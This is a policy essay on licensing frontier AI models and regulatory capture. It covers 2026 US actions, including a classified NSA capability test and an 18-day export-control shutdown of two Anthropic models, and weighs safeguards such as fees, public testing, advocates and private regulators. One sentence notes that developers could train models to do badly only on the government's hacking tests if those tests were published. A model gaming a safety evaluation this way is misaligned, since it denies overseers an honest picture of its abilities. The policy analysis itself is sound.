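In May 2026 the White House invited technology executives to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, then canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks had phoned the president that morning, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), and reportedly told him that some in the industry worried a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, officials would keep making private, case-by-case arrangements and would improvise in a crisis.

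Trump signed a revised version of the order on June 2. It has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models," using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft, before they release it to other trusted partners. The government also helps choose those partners.

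The order says nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because officials can still use powers that other laws give them. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, as is standard for executive orders.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the separate concern that a voluntary review would miss any major developer that declined to take part. Ten days after the order, the government showed it had another way to make a developer cooperate.

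### Eighteen days offline

On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, two of its most capable models. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

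The Commerce Department often sends private letters like this one to companies that export chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that those letters usually concern particular buyers, and a restriction on every foreign national was unprecedented.

The government was concerned that people could get around Fable's safeguards and misuse it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics and that officials described their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a program and fix its flaws. The company replied that this had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

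Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't share. In a letter of June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked three questions whose answers would have helped settle the matter: whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when the models could return.

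On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had made enough progress on the risks to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," Fortune (2026) reported. His letter named the partners, according to Tech Policy Press. A cybersecurity company on the list could use a tool that its unlisted competitors couldn't, so official judgment affected competition among Anthropic's customers as well as among developers.

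The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Its export bureau said it had evaluated the models' "diversion risks," the danger that technology will reach the wrong people (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, DW reported. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). These aims are legitimate, but another developer couldn't learn from them what its own model must do to stay on the market.

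OpenAI had a milder experience. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said it had told the government who they were. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government vetted the partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

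### Was it a license?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amounted to a license. Without clear authority from Congress, the administration had decided what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when developers could release them to everyone.

The libertarian Cato Institute, which opposes requiring approval before release, largely agrees. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) writes that the arrangement may be worse than an "FDA for AI." The FDA has to base its decisions on technical grounds, and a licensing system set up by Congress would normally require published reasons and let companies appeal. Londoño also notes that another private organization had warned about Fable. Without a public process, outsiders can't easily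 tell whether such a complaint comes from a careful researcher or a jealous competitor.

The word "license" literally applied to Anthropic for 18 days, at least for foreign users, but it describes OpenAI's situation more loosely. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, and it may have shared the government's concerns. But it received the request just after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to doubt that it could safely refuse. If other developers have the same doubt, a voluntary review can work much like a license.

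They can't check the terms of that review. The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The public knows about the exemption for open models only through reporting such as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The framework was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public doesn't know. The White House doesn't appear to have released it since.

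It makes sense to keep the NSA's hacking tasks secret. If they were published, developers could train models to do badly on those tasks alone, and attackers might learn what the government can't defend against. But the White House could say which kinds of model the review covers, how long a decision takes and who makes it without revealing the tasks.

A secret threshold makes planning especially difficult. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that a developer can know before training begins how much computation it will use, and therefore whether a compute threshold will apply. The article recommends using compute and ability thresholds only to select models for closer study, since neither a compute figure nor a single test of abilities captures every risk.

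The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 30 didn't settle these questions. It calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Its supporters called it "morally binding," according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but a moral commitment by the companies doesn't limit what officials may do to them.

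### Favor as well as capture

In June 2026 a leading developer lost out while its main competitor could keep selling GPT-5.5, although critics of licensing usually predict that leading developers will gain and startups will lose. The danger was that officials could favor one company over another for their own reasons, even if no company had influenced them.

The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, when it labeled the company a risk to its supply chain. Some observers therefore had grounds to wonder whether the Commerce Department was singling Anthropic out. But the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and it let Anthropic's models return within three weeks. It may have treated Anthropic more harshly because Fable was already on sale when officials heard about the supposed flaw. The Center for American Progress accepts that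 the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Published criteria would have made it much easier to tell whether officials acted fairly. If a rule had said that a model must resist certain attacks, outsiders could have asked whether Fable failed and GPT-5.5 passed. Without such a rule, officials can't prove that they acted fairly, and unfair decisions are hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government that secretly lets one political party use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other.

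Official favor and industry influence can also reinforce each other. If officials can take a product off the market in 90 minutes, companies have a strong reason to please them. Anthropic got its models back through private talks with the administration, and Sacks's telephone call in May had shown how much a well-connected person could achieve. Larkspur would probably struggle to get similar access.

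Larkspur would also find an outage harder to survive. Anthropic could keep selling its other models, but Larkspur has only one. Eighteen days without it would cost about $400,000 in salaries alone, and customers who switched to Brightwater might not come back. Official discretion could therefore hurt a small developer more than the leading developer it hurt first.

Discretion has one clear advantage in a case like this, which is speed. If Fable had really given criminals a powerful new way to attack hospitals, it would have been reckless to leave it on sale while officials spent months writing a rule. That is a good argument for an emergency power, but not for keeping the reasons secret after the emergency is over.

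### Legal limits on official judgment

American law already restricts how officials can license AI. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law first, because courts expect agencies to have clear authority for decisions of great economic and political importance. Just Security similarly predicted that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system without a plausible basis in statute.

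The June directive shows that an agency may be able to do a lot of damage without a new law before a court can rule. The directive's legal basis was doubtful. When someone abroad asks Fable a question, the model stays on Anthropic's computers and only the answer crosses the border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the department's authority plausible. A company sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, leaving the court little time to rule. The export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency.

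The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away something a person has a legal right to, so it protects applicants more under fixed rules. If the law says the authority must approve any model that passes the tests, Larkspur can claim a right to a license once its model passes. If officials may refuse a license at their discretion, Larkspur probably has no such right. Mark and Scher think due process poses little legal risk to a licensing system, but they advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

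The First Amendment, which protects free speech, could matter more. Courts are suspicious of any law that makes people get permission before they speak. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export an encryption program he had written, and a federal court agreed that his software was speech. The case set no binding precedent, and it isn't clear how far its reasoning extends to AI. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people write with it, but not the model's weights.

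They expect courts to accept a licensing system for AI even so, if it has proper safeguards. These might resemble the ones the Supreme Court required of Maryland's film censors in 1965. The censors had to decide quickly, a judge had to be able to review a refusal promptly, and the censors had to prove their case. The last requirement would be awkward for AI licensing, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Courts might not insist on it for a license that depends on testing whether a model can attack a power grid. They would have much more reason to object if officials refused a license because they disliked a model's political answers.

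These protections take time, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, so a licensing law would have to balance the protections against speed. It could, for example, let an official suspend a model for two weeks by giving written reasons, and require a judge's agreement to extend the suspension.

### Bills that would limit it

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. Under its proposal, the government would have to disclose its use of the power, companies could challenge that use in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The center describes two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

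Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, who both signed the June letter to the Commerce Department, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size. It would reduce uncertainty mainly by letting developers know in advance what they have to do.

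The Senate draft would deal more directly with a refusal. Its negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were considering letting the government block certain models it judges unsafe and letting companies challenge the decision in federal court. According to Stan, they had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. The right to challenge a decision is worth little if the law doesn't define "unsafe," because a judge would have no clear standard for reviewing the decision.

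Officials also need options between approving a model and taking it off the market. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to evaluate models and no remedies proportionate to the problem. If the worry about Fable was that it could find flaws in programs, a law might have let officials restrict only that ability while they investigated.

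Even a well-written right of appeal would help Larkspur less than it would help Anthropic. If a court took six months to overturn a mistaken refusal, Larkspur would pay $4 million in salaries while it waited, and by then its model could be out of date. Published tests that Larkspur could run before applying would help it more, because it would seldom need to appeal.

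## Which design features limit capture, and do they work?

Legislators can fairly easily make a license cheaper for small developers, but stopping large ones from influencing the regulator is harder. One of the best-tested protections is barring companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Replacing the licensing agency with private regulators or lawsuits would change whom companies try to influence, and most of these alternatives give up the power to stop a dangerous release.

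### Making a license cheaper

The simplest way to help a small applicant is to charge it less. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992 to help pay for its reviewers. A company with fewer than 500 employees and no drug on the market usually pays nothing for its first application. Medical device makers with annual sales of up to $100 million pay a quarter of the usual fee.

But fees are small next to the cost of testing. With a year's wait and a one-in-five chance of refusal, Larkspur would build its model only if the application cost less than $5.6 million. If the $10 million application consisted of a $1 million fee and $9 million of testing, Larkspur still wouldn't build the model if the fee were waived.

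The government could do some of the testing itself. Pesticide makers need evidence about the residue left on each crop, but sales for minor crops such as herbs often don't justify the tests. Since 1963 a public program called IR-4 has run many of these tests, and its data have supported thousands of approvals. A public laboratory for AI could also reduce Brightwater's influence, because Brightwater couldn't choose which results to submit.

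Guha and colleagues suggest trying regulatory sandboxes before introducing a license, so that companies and officials can learn about the risks together. They report that sandboxes in finance informed regulation and encouraged innovation. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after joining Britain's sandbox. But officials choose which companies take part, so they can favor those they already like.

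Licensing can also be less burdensome if a license covers future versions of a product. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe planned updates in their first application, so that limited changes don't need a new review. This could save a company a lot of waiting. The approach would be harder to use safely for a general-purpose model, because an update meant to make it better at programming could also make it better at hacking.

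### Do review deadlines make products less safe?

In return for drug companies' fees, the FDA promised to decide 90 percent of new drug applications within a set time, which later became 10 months for most drugs. Reviews became much faster, though research cited by Guha and colleagues suggests that the FDA may have saved some of that time by accepting less evidence.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline set by Congress were more likely to prove dangerous. Of these drugs, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

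The FDA said it couldn't reproduce Carpenter's numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. That claim is hard to reconcile with Carpenter's data, in which fewer than a third of approvals came that late.

Carpenter corrected some mistakes and said the FDA's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections could noticeably change the result.

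*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up covering a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these drugs had more problems afterwards. The deadlines may not be the cause, since difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. The researchers tried to compare similar drugs, which reduces this bias but can't remove it.

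Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, told CTV News that the agency could always refuse a drug if it had doubts about safety. But Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs late in the review, when officials decide on a drug's warnings and plan how to manage its risks, so a drug that deserves approval may still go on sale with a poor warning.

Deadlines probably do some harm to safety, though how much is uncertain. An AI authority could reduce this harm by hiring enough reviewers and by having the power to extend a deadline if it publishes its reasons. It would be a mistake to approve applications automatically when the authority misses a deadline, as the 1938 drug law did, or to tie its budget to its speed.

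### Money, expertise and later jobs

An authority that can't judge evidence itself has to trust Brightwater's engineers. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States go to work in government. But public bodies can compete for some of them. Dean Ball, who generally prefers private regulation, acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable people.

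Regulators that hire experts may still get inconsistent judgments. Guha and colleagues cite an experiment in which health inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to report a major violation. Training and peer review made the inspectors more accurate and consistent. Both would probably help AI evaluators too, since they also have to interpret ambiguous evidence.

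Independent funding protects a regulator from politicians, who can otherwise weaken it by withholding money, without changing the law. Congress let the Federal Trade Commission's funding lapse after a dispute over television advertising aimed at children. But funding from industry makes a regulator depend on the companies it oversees. By 2008, fees from drug companies paid for about half of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) $680 million budget for reviewing new drugs. The FDA's right to collect these fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies.

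A levy fixed by law would be safer because companies couldn't bargain over it. But in an industry with five large developers, the authority could still depend heavily on one of them for money. If Brightwater paid 40 percent of the authority's budget, officials would have a reason not to drive it out of business.

Officials may also go easy on companies that might hire them later. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later employed them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lawyers who later left for firms that defend its targets had, on the whole, been tougher than their colleagues. They may have wanted to show future employers how good they were.

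Banning officials from all later work in AI would be excessive and would deter the experts an authority needs. A better rule would stop officials from working for any company whose application they had decided in the past two years. This would target the favoritism that Tabakovic and Wollmann found while leaving officials plenty of other employers.

### Giving outsiders a say

The Federal Communications Commission requires most people who lobby it about a pending rule to file a public summary of what they said. Under a similar requirement for AI, Larkspur would learn that Brightwater had asked for a more expensive test, and could reply. But there is little good evidence that publishing meetings changes decisions, and officials can adapt. After Congress required federal commissions in 1976 to hold their meetings in public, many commissioners did more of their work in writing or through their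 staff.

Small companies and public-interest groups may also lack the money to use the information. Guha and colleagues report an estimate that sending one engineer to meetings that set technical standards can cost more than $300,000 a year. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) cites a finding that industry groups wrote 60 to 65 percent of the responses to proposed US accounting standards.

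In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party to regulation. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on the regulator's negotiations with companies, and have the same power to take a company to court. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. If an official hid evidence that a $1 million test worked as well as a $10 million one, the group could reveal it.

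The closest thing in wide use is the public advocate who represents households when a state sets electricity prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators allowed utilities lower profits where an advocate took part. This is encouraging, but those advocates have the simple goal of lowering bills. An AI advocate would have to care about both safety and competition, which can conflict, so it may be better to fund one advocate for each.

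Companies could capture the advocate as well. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting several groups compete to be the advocate, so that a group that becomes too friendly with the industry can lose the role.

A competition authority could also review the rules. In 1995 Australia's governments agreed to examine about 1,800 laws that restricted competition. They were supposed to remove a restriction unless its benefits exceeded its costs and nothing less restrictive would achieve the same goal. The national government paid the states for making progress. Governments removed many restrictions, but they kept the rule that generally lets only pharmacists own pharmacies, after pharmacists lobbied heavily.

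Reviewing AI rules before they take effect could protect competitors that a later lawsuit might come too late to save. The FTC won its case against North Carolina's dental board, but only after non-dentist teeth whiteners had left the market. A competition authority could ask whether a cheaper test would catch the same dangers, though it would need safety experts to answer that.

### Rules that expire

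In 1976 Colorado began setting expiry dates for its licensing boards, so that legislators had to review each board and decide whether to keep it. Many other states followed, but the reviews have led to few repeals. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years in which a state stopped requiring a license for an occupation. Workers who benefit from a license turn up to defend it, while few of the people it excludes turn up to oppose it.

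Expiry can even help large companies, because it gives them another chance to lobby. The FDA, for example, depends on the fees that companies pay it, so those companies have a strong bargaining position whenever the fees come up for renewal.

An expiry date for the whole licensing law would also be risky, since a deadlocked Congress could let the law lapse just as models became more dangerous. It would be safer for individual tests and thresholds to expire unless the authority justifies keeping them. For example, a requirement that 100 specialists attack each model could fall to 20 after two years unless the authority shows that the extra 80 have found serious dangers the others missed.

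### Private regulators that compete

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government decide what results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them by whatever methods they choose. Every developer, including Clark's own company, Anthropic, would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and one that failed to achieve the required results could lose its license.

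The government might require high confidence that a model doesn't help terrorists make biological weapons. Experts would judge which testing companies could provide that confidence. If the existing test cost $10 million, a company that invented an equally good one for $1 million would want to tell everybody, because it could take customers from its rivals. A regulator licensed in several countries could also save Larkspur from dealing with a different system in each.

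A private regulator could attract customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark accept this risk and rely on the government to check the regulators' results. Officials can do this for self-driving cars by counting accidents. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so the government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that the design was supposed to make less necessary.

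Credit rating agencies illustrate the risk of capture. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and many of the investments that received high ratings later failed. Hadfield and Clark point out that the agencies faced no formal government oversight and were protected from lawsuits over their mistakes. More competition may not have helped. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the two larger agencies gave more generous ratings that were worse at predicting defaults.

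Hadfield and Clark also say that a market for regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a kind of AI. With five frontier developers and three private regulators, losing Brightwater could cost a regulator half its income. The design would probably work better for hiring software or self-driving cars, where regulators would have more customers and could measure results more easily.

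### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A government commission would license private bodies to certify developers and audit them every year. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

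Ball worries about capture by professionals as well as AI developers. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and many others, and a central agency would give them one place to seek restrictions. They could demand, for example, that a licensed professional review everything a model produces in their field. He would therefore give the commission narrow powers, mainly to license the private bodies, investigate them and revoke their licenses. He also suggests limiting how many of a private body's staff can come from the industry, and requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies.

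Ball proposes a clever safeguard against lenient regulators. If the commission revokes a private body's license for negligence, every developer the body certified loses legal protection. A developer would then have a good reason to avoid a body that was lenient with others, because a disaster caused by another developer's model could end its own protection too.

But the threat becomes less believable as a body gets more customers. After the Enron scandal, criminal charges destroyed Arthur Andersen, leaving four large accounting firms. A few years later, prosecutors investigating one of the four, KPMG, settled instead of risking another collapse. A commission might similarly hesitate to remove protection from three of the five leading AI developers at once.

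Larkspur could release a model without a certificate, so this design is much less of a barrier to entry than a license. It would still favor Brightwater somewhat. People usually sue whoever has the most money, as Ball notes, so protection from lawsuits is worth more to a rich company. Hospitals and banks might also refuse to buy from an uncertified developer.

The drawback is that a careless developer could choose not to get certified. People harmed by the misuse of a certified model would also usually lose the right to sue its developer. Ball suggests that legislators could limit this protection from lawsuits to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. This would keep some pressure on Brightwater to prevent disasters, but very little on Larkspur, which couldn't pay such a sum anyway.

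### Doing without a license

Guha and colleagues compare licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, and Ball discusses liability. All four alternatives to licensing would let Larkspur release a model without an official's permission, but companies could still try to influence them.

| Approach | How companies could influence it | What safety it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | By leaving out awkward facts that officials can't check | A developer can release a dangerous model as long as it describes the model |
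| Registration | By lobbying over who has to register and what they must report | Officials know about a dangerous model but can't stop it |
| Auditing | By choosing lenient auditors or restricting what they see | A bad result may not prevent a release |
| Liability | By asking legislators for immunity or a limit on damages | Courts act after the harm, and the developer may be unable to pay |

Liability leaves Brightwater no licensing agency to influence, and juries are hard to lobby. But lawsuits are slow and wasteful. Ball estimates that victims receive only about half of the money paid in American injury cases, compared with 85 percent under a federal program for people injured by vaccines. He also argues that courts would tend to blame open-weight developers however careful they were, because a closed model can always have stronger safeguards. Liability could therefore exclude some of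 the same developers that a badly written license would.

Guha and colleagues recommend starting with reports of harmful incidents, which several federal agencies already collect in other industries. This would cost Larkspur little and help officials learn which dangers need rules. Reporting works best when small accidents warn of larger ones. The break-in at Hugging Face was such a warning, but an engineered pandemic might happen without any smaller incident first.

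They also favor outside audits, provided the auditors are truly independent. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it had apparently restricted what the auditor examined. People could read the results only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another seller of such software, helped frame the questions for its own audit and lobbied for the New York City law that requires audits of hiring software.

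There is strong evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may not explain the whole improvement. But an AI law could easily copy all of these changes by collecting a levy from developers and letting a public body assign the auditors.

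Auditors also need oversight. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms under the SEC's supervision. Guha and colleagues cite research finding that its inspections improved audits in the United States and abroad. Yet the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it inspected in 2022. Critics disagree about whether the board is too soft on the firms or too fussy about technicalities.

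Auditing doesn't remove the cost problem, because a thorough audit could cost Larkspur about as much as the testing required for a license. It also leaves open what happens when an auditor finds something dangerous. Guha and colleagues observe that an audit requirement can work as a license if the government must review every audit before a release.
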